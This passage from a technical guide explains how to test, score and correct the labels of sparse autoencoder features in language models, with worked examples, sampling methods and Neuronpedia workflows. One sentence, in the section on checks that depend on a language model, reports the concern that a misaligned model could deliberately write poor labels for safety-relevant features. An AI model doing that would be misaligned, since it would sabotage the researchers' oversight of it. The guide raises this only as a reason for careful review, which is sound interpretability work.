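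Output features are a problem for every score based on inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. Its label scored only 0.6 on detection. A label can also score well but mislead anyone who changes the feature's activity. According to Paulo and colleagues, Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that automatic scores for neuron labels were a poor guide to how well the labels predicted the effects of intervening on the neurons.

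Paulo and colleagues therefore added an intervention score, which compares text the model generates with and without a change to the feature:

S = average of [log p(label | changed text) − log p(label | ordinary text)]

Here p is the probability that a scorer assigns to the label after reading the text. The intervention score is high if changing the feature makes the label easier to guess. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so a pipeline that discards all of them will lose some with clear effects.

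### Scores on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high scores show that a dictionary has captured what a model learned. If they do, a model that has learned nothing should score badly. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE.

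For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random representation, which left no consistent pattern to find. The control scored near chance, so the test can detect a complete absence of structure.

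The likely explanation is that a random network still represents the same token consistently, so an SAE can find features for single tokens, which are easy to predict. One feature from an untrained model was active on "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. The explainer's label, which began with "Nouns denoting people who train others", assigned a meaning to a feature that only tracked the word.

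Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in random ones it stayed low. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had labels that scored well. The result concerns average scores, which can be high even for a dictionary made up largely of single-word detectors. A label such as "the word 'trainers'" would be accurate and score well, but it would reveal nothing about what the model had learned. The researchers do not claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models.

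Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. In a test with 50 activating passages and 50 random negatives per feature, labels for this version scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a normal SAE.

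This is less damaging than it appears, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to change, and the encoder, which determines when a feature is active, could learn without restriction. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The labels in this test describe inputs, so the frozen encoder is the more relevant comparison, and there the scores did differ. Paulo and colleagues' intervention score also distinguished a trained SAE from a random one.

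Testing a whole dictionary can also produce many false positives. A test that wrongly passes 5% of meaningless features would pass about 13,000 in a dictionary of 262,144 such features. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* addresses this with a test that compares the model with and without each feature and limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. The test can establish that the model needs a feature for some task, but it does not check the wording of the label.

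### Labels that a model tests and rewrites

In agentic labelling, a language model proposes a label, designs experiments to test it and revises it based on the results. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 for all of these steps. GPT-5 first proposes four hypotheses from a feature's ten strongest examples. For each hypothesis, it writes a text that should activate the feature. The system then runs the text through the model under study and measures the feature's activity.

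GPT-5 then accepts the hypothesis, rejects it after repeated failures, or rewords it if the result only partly fits. If the result contradicts the hypothesis outright, GPT-5 can keep the wording and try a different text. Finally, it combines the accepted hypotheses into one label, which may list several meanings.

The existing label for a feature in Qwen3 4B described English negative contractions with "n't". The feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't", so the new label narrowed the description to "can't". Another feature, in Gemma 2 2B, had a label about synchronising parallel programs. Tests confirmed that it was active on locks in Python, C++ and Java code, and showed that it was inactive on a sentence about a door lock. A reviewer who read only activating examples would have no direct evidence for either limit.

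Han and colleagues compared these labels with ones GPT-5 wrote in a single pass, using ten features from each of twelve layers across three models. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from the label that activate the feature at more than half its highest known strength. Averaged over the twelve layers, it was 0.30 for the single-pass labels and 0.59 for the revised ones. Predictive accuracy, a simulation score on passages withheld from the explainer, rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71. The gain in predictive accuracy is probably the better measure of how much the labels improved, because generative accuracy closely resembles the test the system uses to revise them.

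Generative accuracy also favours narrow labels. If a feature were active on every contraction with "n't", sentences written from the label "can't" would all activate it, and the label would get a perfect score despite missing most of what the feature responds to. SAGE can guard against this by testing text outside the label, as it did with "won't" and "don't", but doing so does not raise the generative score.

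Each turn of agentic revision uses about 26,500 tokens, compared with about 17,000 for scoring a label on 100 passages by detection. One turn for every feature in a dictionary of 262,144 would take about 7 billion tokens, and a feature may need several turns. For now, agentic revision suits a selected group of features better than a whole dictionary.

Training can move some of this work out of the labelling stage. In *SAEExplainer*, an explainer model writes several candidate labels for each training feature, and another model writes texts from each candidate. Training rewards labels whose texts strongly activate the feature over plausible labels whose texts do not. In tests on two layers in each of three models, the explainer's labels had a generative accuracy of 27% to 58%, against 16% to 38% for Neuronpedia's default labels. Even with the better labels, around half or more of the texts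 usually failed.

The reward depends on the single most activating text, so a label can earn a high reward if it names one real trigger among several irrelevant terms. The text that activated the Dart feature contained "package:flutter", "dart:core", "Zone", "async" and "Future". A reviewer would have to test these terms separately to learn which ones activated the feature.

A stricter approach is to look for evidence that a label is wrong. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines features that seemed to represent reasoning because they were more active on reasoning text. The team inserted tokens into text to see whether simple cues alone could activate the features, and used a language model to search for counterexamples. The version published as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*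 concludes that such features can respond to simple patterns that accompany reasoning. Reading more activating examples would not reveal this, because the reasoning and the cues appear together in them.

### Which errors each check detects

| Check | Errors it can detect | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detection or fuzzing with random negatives | Wrong subject; too narrow, if weak examples are included; so broad that it fits most text | Moderately broad labels such as "animals"; missing context; wrong effects |
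| The same with close negatives | Moderately broad labels; missing context, as with "belt" | Wrong effects; failures in languages absent from the test |
| Text written from the label | Too broad; missing the exact wording or context | Too narrow; missing a second meaning |
| Sensitivity, measured without a label | Features inactive on text like their own examples | Any error in the label's wording |
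| Steering or intervention score | Wrong claims about the output | Wrong claims about the inputs |
| The same sentences in other languages or scripts | Limits on the range of inputs | Errors that affect every version alike |

Several of these checks can miss absorption. Text written from the label "words starting with S" will contain many such words, so feature 6,510 will be active somewhere in it even though it does not activate on "short". Noisy features, by contrast, do badly on most checks, but no single score shows whether a better label exists.

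Most of these checks also rely on a language model to apply the label or write the test text. Schulz and Fallows tried their method on an artificial feature for palindromes and got the label "a", because the scorer could not recognise palindromes even when given the correct label. They also raise the possibility that a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) could deliberately write poor labels for safety-relevant features. Their method removes the explainer but still uses a language model as the scorer.

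## The evidence a reviewer needs

An explainer writes most labels from activating examples alone. A reviewer who reads the same examples will tend to miss whatever the explainer missed, so a useful review also needs other kinds of evidence. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence for a label. They call it weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, and moderate if the label predicts which new passages activate the feature and which do not. Stronger evidence comes from close negatives, counterexamples, and tests that distinguish the feature from similar ones.

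### Examples and close non-examples

The strongest activating examples are the quickest way to find out what a feature might be about. For feature 4,117, ten passages about postponed matches and hearings would suggest postponement. A reviewer can use these examples to test the label's claim about which inputs activate the feature, but only where the feature is most active.

Strong examples also tend to share several properties. If all ten passages come from sports news, the feature might respond to postponement, to fixture lists or to sports reporting in general. It might even respond to something missing from the passages. *What is Missing?* (2026) examines neurons that respond to the absence of a concept. This requires a steady positive input that keeps the neuron active when the concept is absent. A reviewer who looks only at what the strongest examples contain would not discover that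 a feature responds to an absence.

With examples from every level of activity, a reviewer can check whether the label still fits when the feature is weakly active. Tian and colleagues combined each feature's ten strongest examples with five others, favouring the more active ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest and five from each quarter of the range. Knowing how common each level is also helps, because a label that fits only the strongest examples may cover little of the feature's activity. The tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how common each level is in a histogram. But every passage in these samples activates the feature, so a reviewer cannot detect low recall from them.

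Close non-examples, called close negatives in automatic scoring, fill that gap. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured how much such evidence helps, using SAE features from vision models. For each test set, they selected 1,000 features and, for each feature, five pairs of similar-looking images in which one activated the feature much more strongly than the other. A judge model, GPT-5.6-Terra, had to pick the more activating image in each pair, so chance was 50%. The table gives the judge's accuracy on bird photographs for one vision model.

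| Evidence the judge received | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A written label | 62.8% |
| Strongest examples | 66.3% |
| Strongest examples and steering results | 68.2% |
| Strongest examples and low-activation examples | 73.0% |
| All three kinds of evidence | 74.8% |

Low-activation examples improved the judge's accuracy in all eight combinations of vision model and image collection, by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The judge was also more accurate with the examples than with a label the same model had written from them, so a reviewer should see the examples when judging the label. But the judge may have matched images partly by appearance, and nobody has shown that people would benefit as much.

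A reviewer can find close non-examples by searching ordinary text for the labelled concept and keeping the passages on which the feature is inactive. The reviewer can also use text that activates a feature with a similar direction but not the feature under review, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does.

### Text the reviewer writes

The reviewer can also write a passage, run the model on it and check the feature's activity. This can test the claim about inputs on borderline cases, and the claim about range in languages or styles missing from the examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that such a test must hold constant whatever the label claims is irrelevant. A feature for a grammatical contrast should stay active when the vocabulary changes, but a feature for a particular word need not.

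For feature 4,117, the label "words and phrases about postponing an event" makes predictions such as these:

| Test passage | Prediction from the label | What the opposite result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "They put the launch off until June" | Active | The feature responds to particular words, such as "postponed" |
| "They cancelled the launch" | Inactive | The feature covers disrupted plans more generally |
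| "They set the launch for June" | Inactive | The feature responds to dates or scheduling |
| "Przełożyli premierę na czerwiec" (Polish for "They postponed the premiere to June") | Active | The label needs a limit on language |

A short passage can fail to activate a feature for reasons unrelated to what the reviewer is testing. Tian and colleagues found that many features were inactive even on shortened versions of their own examples, apparently because they needed more context. Changing one thing in a real activating example is therefore safer than writing a sentence from scratch. If the feature becomes inactive when only "postponed" is changed to "put off", the wording is the likely cause.

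Reviewers who write their own test passages can test only the possibilities they think of, but a program can search more widely for single words. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) can insert tokens from the model's whole vocabulary into a template, such as "The" followed by the token, and check which ones activate the feature. It can then adjust the template to look for triggers that depend on context.

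### Promoted tokens and steering

None of this evidence helps a reviewer check the claim about effects. The easiest evidence to obtain for that claim is the list of promoted tokens that Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave their explainer. The list is a prediction from the model's weights, so it can miss effects that pass through later layers.

The token list is stronger evidence in later layers than in early ones. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) amplified features in two Gemma 2 models and measured how far each one raised the tokens on its list. Features that did this well appeared mainly in later layers. So an incoherent list from an early layer is a poor reason to reject a label, but if a late-layer list is coherent and conflicts with the label, there is good reason to doubt the label's claim about the feature's effects.

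Steering lets a reviewer observe a feature's effect instead of predicting it. It can also distinguish between properties that always occur together in the examples. Gu and colleagues describe a feature that seemed to represent birds' pale tail feathers, but its examples could also fit the tail's pose, its prominence or a bird in flight. When they increased the feature's activity and reconstructed the image from the changed activations, the tail turned a brighter white, which suggested that the feature represented colour.

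Steering results are easy to over-interpret, starting with how the edit is made. An SAE reproduces activations imperfectly, so replacing the original activations with the SAE's edited version changes more than the chosen feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference:

h' = h + D(z' − z)

Here h is the original list of activations, z is the list of feature strengths before the edit, z' is the list of strengths after it, and D is the table of feature directions. If z' equals z, the activations stay exactly as they were, so a reviewer can check that the procedure itself does no damage by running it without changing any feature strengths.

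According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), steering along one feature's direction also activates features with nearby directions. If those neighbours promote the same behaviour, a feature in a crowded region needs less amplification to change the output than an isolated one. A strong effect may therefore come partly from the neighbours, and a weak effect at a single strength may only mean that the feature is isolated and needs more amplification. Testing several strengths, and steering random features by the same amount for comparison, helps with both problems.

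The intervention may not change the feature's activity as intended. When Gu and colleagues fed their reconstructed images back into the vision model, the activity of individual features had changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The image reconstruction adds its own errors, so this figure does not apply to text.

A successful intervention also does not show that the model normally uses the feature that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answer through a previously inactive route. Conversely, switching off a feature that the model uses may change nothing if another route supplies the same information. Steering is good evidence for a label such as "raises the probability of words about war", but weaker evidence for a label about the feature's role in the model's ordinary reasoning.

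### Features with similar directions

Neighbouring features also help a reviewer judge how precise the label is. If feature 4,117 had a close neighbour labelled "adjourned court proceedings", the reviewer could check passages about adjourned trials. If both features are active on them, the two features overlap on one concept. If only the neighbour is active, feature 4,117's label, "postponing an event", needs an exception for courts. Absorption can produce this second pattern, as it did with the "starts with S" feature.

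*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining features with similar representations improves steering, as one would expect if neighbours often share a concept. But a close neighbour is not in itself a sign of a bad feature. Across 2,061 features, Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between a feature's sensitivity and its similarity to its nearest neighbour. The neighbour's label may be wrong, so the reviewer should compare the passages that activate the two features before relying on a difference between their labels.

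### Why the strongest examples measure only one side of the fit

In many human evaluations, raters have seen only the first of these kinds of evidence, the strongest examples, and decided whether the label describes them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with the example of a neuron that responds to pets. Suppose a collection has six images, and the neuron is active on those of two dogs and a cat but not on those of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Overlap is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

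| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Raters who see only the three activating images measure precision (the paper uses the opposite convention and calls this recall). They can reject "dog" and "cat", but "pet" and "animal" both score 1. Testing only images that fit the label fails to rule out labels that are too narrow, so "dog", "cat" and "pet" all score 1.

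Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into a general test of 18 measures. They took neurons with a known or best-fitting concept and distorted the record of where the concept was present, either by deleting half of the cases at random or by adding one false case for every true one. A sound measure should give a lower score after each distortion. The score from rating the strongest examples fell after the deletions for 98.7% of neurons and after the additions for none. Only five measures passed both tests, including correlation and the overlap in the table.

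Adding a few random inputs to the strongest examples is not enough. After the false additions, correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons when the researchers computed it over the whole collection, but for only 60.3% when they used 25 of the most activating inputs and 25 random ones. The strongest inputs are so overrepresented in this sample that correlation behaves much like a rating of the strongest examples.

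### Estimating the whole fit from a sample

In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues keep correlation as the measure and reduce the cost of estimating it with human raters. They tested neurons in late layers of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, so their numbers do not transfer directly to SAE features in language models.

Let a be the neuron's activity on an image, and let c be 1 if the labelled concept is present and 0 if it is not. Subtract the average from each and divide by its standard deviation to get A and C. The correlation is then

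r = average of A × C over all images

The correlation between a feature's activity and the labelled concept is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, and it drops if the label is too broad or too narrow. If the earlier feature that is active only on passages about cats is simply on or off, the label "cats" has a correlation of 1. The label "animals" scored 0.99 with random negatives, but its correlation is only about 0.44. The label "black cats" has a correlation of about 0.45 if one cat passage in five concerns black cats.

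People have to supply c, and showing raters all 50,000 images in the test collection would cost about $600 for a single label. A study of a few thousand neurons could approach $1 million. A uniform random sample is cheaper but usually fails for rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing no examples of it, in which case the correlation cannot be estimated.

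Importance sampling draws informative images more often and corrects for this afterwards. The ideal is to draw each image in proportion to the size of A × C, its contribution to the correlation. Nobody knows C before the raters have answered, so the researchers substitute an estimate from SigLIP, an inexpensive model that measures how well an image matches a phrase. They then mix these guided probabilities, g, with uniform ones:

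q = 0.8 × g + 0.2 × (1/N)

N is the number of images and q is the probability of drawing a given image. The uniform part ensures every image can appear, including those SigLIP scores inaccurately.

Without a correction, the estimate would be badly distorted, because the sample contains far too many images with the concept. Each sampled image therefore gets a weight equal to its uniform probability divided by the probability actually used:

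w = (1/N) / q

estimated r = average of w × A × C over the sampled images

With 50,000 images, the uniform probability is 0.00002. Suppose SigLIP's estimate and the neuron's activity give an image a guided probability of 0.002. Then q is about 0.0016, so the image is about 80 times as likely to appear as under uniform sampling, and its weight is about 1/80. An image with a guided probability of zero has a q of 0.000004 and a weight of 5. The uniform part limits every weight to at most 5, which prevents one unlikely image from dominating the result.

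The published version reports that this method reaches the same accuracy with about 13 times fewer inputs, while the 2025 preprint reported about 30 times fewer. The gain depends on how well the guide model recognises the concept. In a simulation with 180 images per neuron, Oikarinen and colleagues found that the average error in the correlation fell from 0.677 to 0.089 for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, but only from 0.271 to 0.268 for concepts it could barely recognise. Sampling by the neuron's activity alone, without a guide model, was less efficient than guided sampling but much better than uniform sampling. This version would be the easiest to adapt to text, where some labels may have no suitable guide.

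### Pooling ratings that may be wrong

Raters make mistakes, and when a concept is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false positives than true ones. In the preprint, Oikarinen and colleagues put the error rate at 13% and the prior, the probability before any votes that an image contains the concept, at 1%. If three raters looked at each of 1,000 images, ten of which contained the concept, a majority vote would accept about 46 images without the concept and about 10 with it.

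The researchers instead use Bayes' rule, which weighs the votes against the prior:

P(present | votes) = P(votes | present) × prior / [P(votes | present) × prior + P(votes | absent) × (1 − prior)]

If all three raters vote yes, either all three are right or all three are wrong:

(0.87³ × 0.01) / (0.87³ × 0.01 + 0.13³ × 0.99) ≈ 0.75

If two vote yes and one votes no, the no vote cancels one of the yes votes, and a single yes vote remains to set against the prior:

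(0.87² × 0.13 × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.13 × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.87 × 0.99) ≈ 0.06

A majority vote would count the concept as present in both cases, although the probability is about 75% in the first and only 6% in the second. The method uses these probabilities as the values of c in the correlation, without rounding them to yes or no.

The published version revised the error rate to about 23% and the prior to 5%. With those values, three yes votes give about a 66% probability that the image contains the concept, and two out of three give about 15%, so the conclusion stands. The exact prior matters little for the final correlation, which performed well with priors from 2% to 20%. SigLIP can also supply a separate prior for each image, which makes sense after importance sampling because the sampling selects images that are likely to contain the concept. With a prior of 30% and the original error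 rate, two yes votes out of three would give about 74%.

The calculation assumes that raters err independently and equally often. Vague labels break this assumption because several people can misread the same phrase in the same way. The researchers also tried a model in which some images were harder than others, but it did slightly worse. Better raters would help more directly. The crowd workers in the validation study reached 0.395 on a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), while three of the researchers reached 0.774 on a sample of the same task.

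Pooling cut the number of ratings needed per image to about a third. Together with importance sampling, it cut the cost of the main study by a factor of about 40, from an estimated $90,000 to $2,160. The study tested 1,000 neuron-label pairs, with 180 images per pair and three ratings per image. The best labelling method averaged a correlation of only about 0.2. It was the only method designed to explain the whole range of activity, and it beat two methods that use language models to write labels from highly activating images.

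Paying for human ratings was not always worthwhile. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per pair, or 100 when the ratings were combined with SigLIP's priors. The combination was most accurate between about 100 and 1,000 ratings per pair, and human ratings alone were most accurate above that. At the study's 540 ratings per pair, the researchers expected an error of about 20% in each correlation, which is acceptable for comparing methods over 100 neurons but imprecise for accepting or rejecting one label. The method also tests only the claim about inputs, and crowd workers may misjudge concepts that require specialist knowledge.

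### A short review procedure

A reviewer working through a dictionary cannot collect 540 ratings per label, but can still check both sides of the fit. The agent in *automating interpretability with agents* works much as a researcher uses Neuronpedia, gathering the strongest examples, samples from across the range, and promoted tokens before forming a hypothesis. A person can do the same in four steps.

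1. **Form a hypothesis from the examples.** Keep the label hidden, read strong and weak activating examples, and write down what they seem to share. Seeing the label first may anchor the reviewer on its wording.
2. **Read the label.** Work out what it claims about inputs, effects and range. Any difference from the reviewer's own description is a good place to start testing.
3. **Try to refute it.** For inputs, find or write passages that fit the label but differ from the examples, along with close non-examples, and check the neighbouring features. For effects, look at the promoted tokens and steer the feature. For range, change the language, script or style. Five varied passages go a long way against a seriously overbroad label: if the feature is active on only half of the passages that fit, the chance that all five activate it is about 3%. If it is active on 80%, the chance is 33%, so smaller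 gaps need more passages.
4. **Decide.** Accept the label only for the claims that the tests covered. If feature 4,117 passes every test on English passages and nobody has steered it, the reviewer can approve "words and phrases about postponing an event" for finding English text, and should leave its effect on the output marked as untested.

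## Correcting a label and the tools for it

When a test refutes part of a label, the reviewer can correct the label by rewording it, limiting what it claims, or taking the label or the feature out of use. Scoring, voting and diagnosis can show that a label needs correction, but they don't change its wording. For instance, Kim and colleagues' system, DECODE, diagnoses labels without rewriting them.

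Neuronpedia's page for feature 25,847 in a dictionary for Pythia-70M has the label "mentions of 'people' in various contexts", followed by the note "No Scores". Adding a score would replace the note but would not make the vague label more specific.

### Choosing a correction

| Action | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reword | The feature has one clear pattern, which the label gets wrong | "Web development instructions" becomes "the programming language Dart" |
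| Narrow the range | The label fails on an identifiable kind of input | "Olympic athletes, unreliable in Serbian Cyrillic" |
| Give several meanings | The examples fall into groups, each with its own clear pattern | "Quantities; personal experiences; indefinite articles" |
| Add an effect | Steering reveals an effect that the inputs do not suggest | "Competition in business; when amplified, promotes talk of war" |
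| Mark as uninterpretable | Varied evidence and repeated attempts reveal no pattern | "No coherent pattern found" |
| Defer | Evidence is missing, or the reviewer cannot judge it | "Only three activating examples" |
| Withdraw from use | The feature is unfit for a particular job, whatever its label | "Words starting with S", as a way to count such words |

A rewording can introduce a claim that nobody has tested. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025), by Neuronpedia's creator, gives several old labels and their replacements from an automatic method. This method shows the explainer each feature's promoted tokens and the tokens that directly follow the points of strongest activity. One feature in Gemma 2 2B had the label "citation numbers". The token after the strongest activity was "8" in every example, so the new label is "say 8".

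That label is much more exact, but it implies that the feature makes the model produce an 8. The evidence was only that an 8 came next in the sampled text, and the feature's promoted tokens were unrelated to the number. The feature could have this effect through later layers, so the label may well be right. A reviewer should still steer the feature before accepting the label.

In another of Lin's examples, the old label described a mix of locations, political words and code. The new method labeled the feature "cities" because the tokens it promoted were all cities. This replaces a claim about inputs with a claim about effects, and the feature may still be active on political words and code. Someone who used the feature to find passages about cities could get many irrelevant ones. Unless further tests rule out the old description, a safer correction would keep both claims, such as "active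 on locations, political words and code; promotes city names".

A reviewer marks a feature as uninterpretable after examining enough varied evidence and finding no pattern, and defers it when someone still has to look, perhaps because the feature is active on Tamil legal texts that the reviewer cannot read. Both decisions leave the feature without a usable label, so the old one should be hidden. Otherwise, people will keep finding the feature through search and mistake the old label for a finding.

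A reviewer may need to withdraw a feature even if its label is roughly right. Someone studying how a model represents spelling could start with feature 6,510, but an auditor could not use it to count words starting with S, because it does not activate on "short". The reviewer should therefore state which use they are ruling out.

### Two corrections to one label

Feature 4,117 has the label "words and phrases about postponing an event". Suppose a reviewer writes 20 English passages that fit the label and 20 close non-examples. The feature is active on 19 of the 20 that fit. It is also active on nine of the ten non-examples about postponed payments and deadlines, but on none of the ten about cancellations and first-time bookings. The label is too narrow, so the reviewer changes it to "putting something off until later".

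The new label fits 30 of the same 40 passages. The feature activates on 28 of those 30 and on none of the other ten. But the reviewer chose the wording with these passages in mind, so a fair retest needs new ones. The reviewer writes 20 more that fit the new label, including seven about chores, such as "I'll do the laundry tomorrow". The feature activates on the other 13 but on none of the seven about chores, so the first correction made the label too broad.

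The second correction is "postponing an arranged event, payment or deadline". To retest, the reviewer writes another 40 passages and checks all three labels against them. A passage counts as an error for a label if it fits the label but does not activate the feature, or activates the feature but does not fit the label.

| Passages about | Number | Active | Errors, original label | Errors, first correction | Errors, second correction |
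|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed events | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Postponed payments and deadlines | 12 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Chores put off | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Cancellations and first bookings | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 19 | 13 | 11 | 3 |

The first correction barely improved on the original, with 11 errors against 13. The second is clearly better, so the reviewer accepts it. The feature activated on 18 of the 20 passages that fit the label, but its true activation rate on such passages could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. All the passages were in English and nobody steered the feature, so its behaviour in other languages and its effect on the output are untested.

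### Names that hold for one prompt

Researchers also name features in attribution graphs, and those names have to be accurate only for that graph's prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, for example, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". They grouped similar features in the graph and gave each group a name, such as "say DAG", that describes its role in producing the acronym.

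Suppose feature 4,117 appears in a graph for the prompt "The judge moved Monday's hearing to", and a researcher names it "court hearing moved". If someone copies that name into the dictionary, it becomes a claim about every input. If only six of every 100 activating passages concern court hearings, the copied label has a precision of 6%. People looking for legal features would find this one and get mostly passages about football matches and late payments, while people looking for postponed payments would probably miss it. More steering on the original prompt would not expose the mistake, because the name is accurate there.

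Copying a supernode's name to its features can do more damage, because the name describes the group. The researcher might combine feature 4,117 with a feature for weekdays and another for prepositions before dates, and call the group "say a later day". None of the three features has that meaning by itself, so copying the name to each of them would create three identical wrong labels.

Applying a dictionary label to a graph node is less risky than adding a graph label to the dictionary. A dictionary label is a reasonable first name for a node, and Neuronpedia's graphs show such labels by default. If the label seems wrong in one graph, the researcher can rename the node there, but should change the dictionary only after tests on other prompts show the same problem.

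The file format for graphs has no field for whether a name applies only to the prompt or to the whole dictionary, so anyone who reuses these names has to find that out some other way. According to Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*, each node in a graph file has a text field for its name. A node is one feature at one position in the prompt, so the same feature could have two names in the same graph.

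### What to record

A record of the correction lets other people judge it, reverse it or find work that relied on the old wording. For the second correction to feature 4,117, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Model name; dictionary for layer 12, 16,384 features, release 1.0; feature 4,117 |
| Old label | "Putting something off until later" |
| New label | "Postponing an arranged event, payment or deadline" |
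| Reason | Too broad: inactive on all seven passages about chores |
| Evidence | 40 new English passages with the feature's activity on each; errors fell from 11 to 3 |
| Not tested | Other languages; effect on the output |
| Scope | Whole dictionary |
| Author and date | A. Nowak, 2 December 2026 |
| Replaces | Correction of 1 December 2026 |

The record of a correction should include the old label's exact wording, so that people can search for copies that may survive in papers, saved graphs and downloaded data. It should also include the passages used as evidence, so that a later reviewer can rerun them instead of trusting the totals. Listing what nobody tested keeps readers from taking the correction as approval of every claim the new label might seem to make.

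The feature's number is not enough to identify it. Neuronpedia identifies a feature by its model, its source (which gives the layer and usually the type or size of dictionary) and its index, as in "gemma-2-2b/3-gemmascope-att-16k/4232". A record also needs the dictionary's version. If the developers retrain a dictionary and keep its name, feature 4,117 in the new version may have nothing to do with postponement, and the correction would then introduce an error.

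If a language model wrote the new label, the record should name the explainer and the labelling method. Neuronpedia already provides much of this information. Its *np_acts-logits-general* page, for example, lists a labelling method's author and settings and links to the exact version of its code.

### Correcting labels on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is the most direct place to publish a correction for the dictionaries it hosts. Visitors can search its 50 million features and other directions by label, or run a text through a model to see which ones the text activates. The second method can find a feature even if its label is wrong.

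Each feature's page includes a dashboard with the feature's strongest activating examples, the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and statistics on its activity. A visitor can also enter a passage and see how active the feature is on it. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* explains that the developers added these live tests because the strongest examples can mislead.

According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* page, visitors can add their own labels, vote for labels and comment on the feature. A language model has scored some labels out of 100, and clicking on a score shows how the model reached it. To correct feature 4,117, the reviewer could therefore test the passages on its page, submit the new label, compare the two labels' scores and explain the change in a comment.

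A new label appears alongside the existing ones, so readers may see old and new labels together. The documentation does not describe a vote count or score at which the new label would replace the old one. Until the old label disappears, people may keep using it, and a search may still match its wording.

The reviewer also has to save the test results, because Neuronpedia does not cache one-time activation tests on a feature, according to its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025). The site may credit a submitted label or vote to the contributor's public username, but contributors can change their usernames at any time and can ask Neuronpedia to delete their data. A username is therefore less reliable than an author field in a permanent record.

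People can also get labels through Neuronpedia's public API or, for some dictionaries, as bulk downloads, according to its *API and Exports* page. Anyone who downloaded a dictionary before a label was corrected still has the old label, and Neuronpedia documents no way to notify them.

Teams with unpublished dictionaries can run their own public or private copy of Neuronpedia (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). Corrections made there stay in that copy's database. To share them, the team can export its labels and have Neuronpedia's staff upload them to a public collection, from which other copies can import them. In March 2025, Lin described this process as unfinished.

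Writing labels was once the main activity on Neuronpedia. The site started in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, then became a role-playing game in which players wrote labels and competed on leaderboards. Players submitted more than 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Neuronpedia closed the game in early 2024 to focus on tools for researchers.

### Naming nodes and groups in circuit-tracer

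The open-source library circuit-tracer builds attribution graphs and lets people annotate them. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of part of a layer from that part's input. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced the library's release in May 2025, along with a version on Neuronpedia that needs no programming.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person turns a graph into an explanation. The user first removes the less influential nodes and connections. Clicking on a remaining node shows which nodes influenced it most and which it influenced. If the node is a feature, the user also sees the examples that activate it most strongly and the tokens it promotes, and can use these to rename it. The user then pins the important nodes to a smaller diagram and combines those with similar functions into supernodes.

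According to the *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, users can click "Edit" to rename a selected node, hold G while clicking nodes to group them, and click the text below a supernode to rename it. Users can also remove a node from a group, which is useful when a test shows that it does not belong. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a language model to group the nodes.

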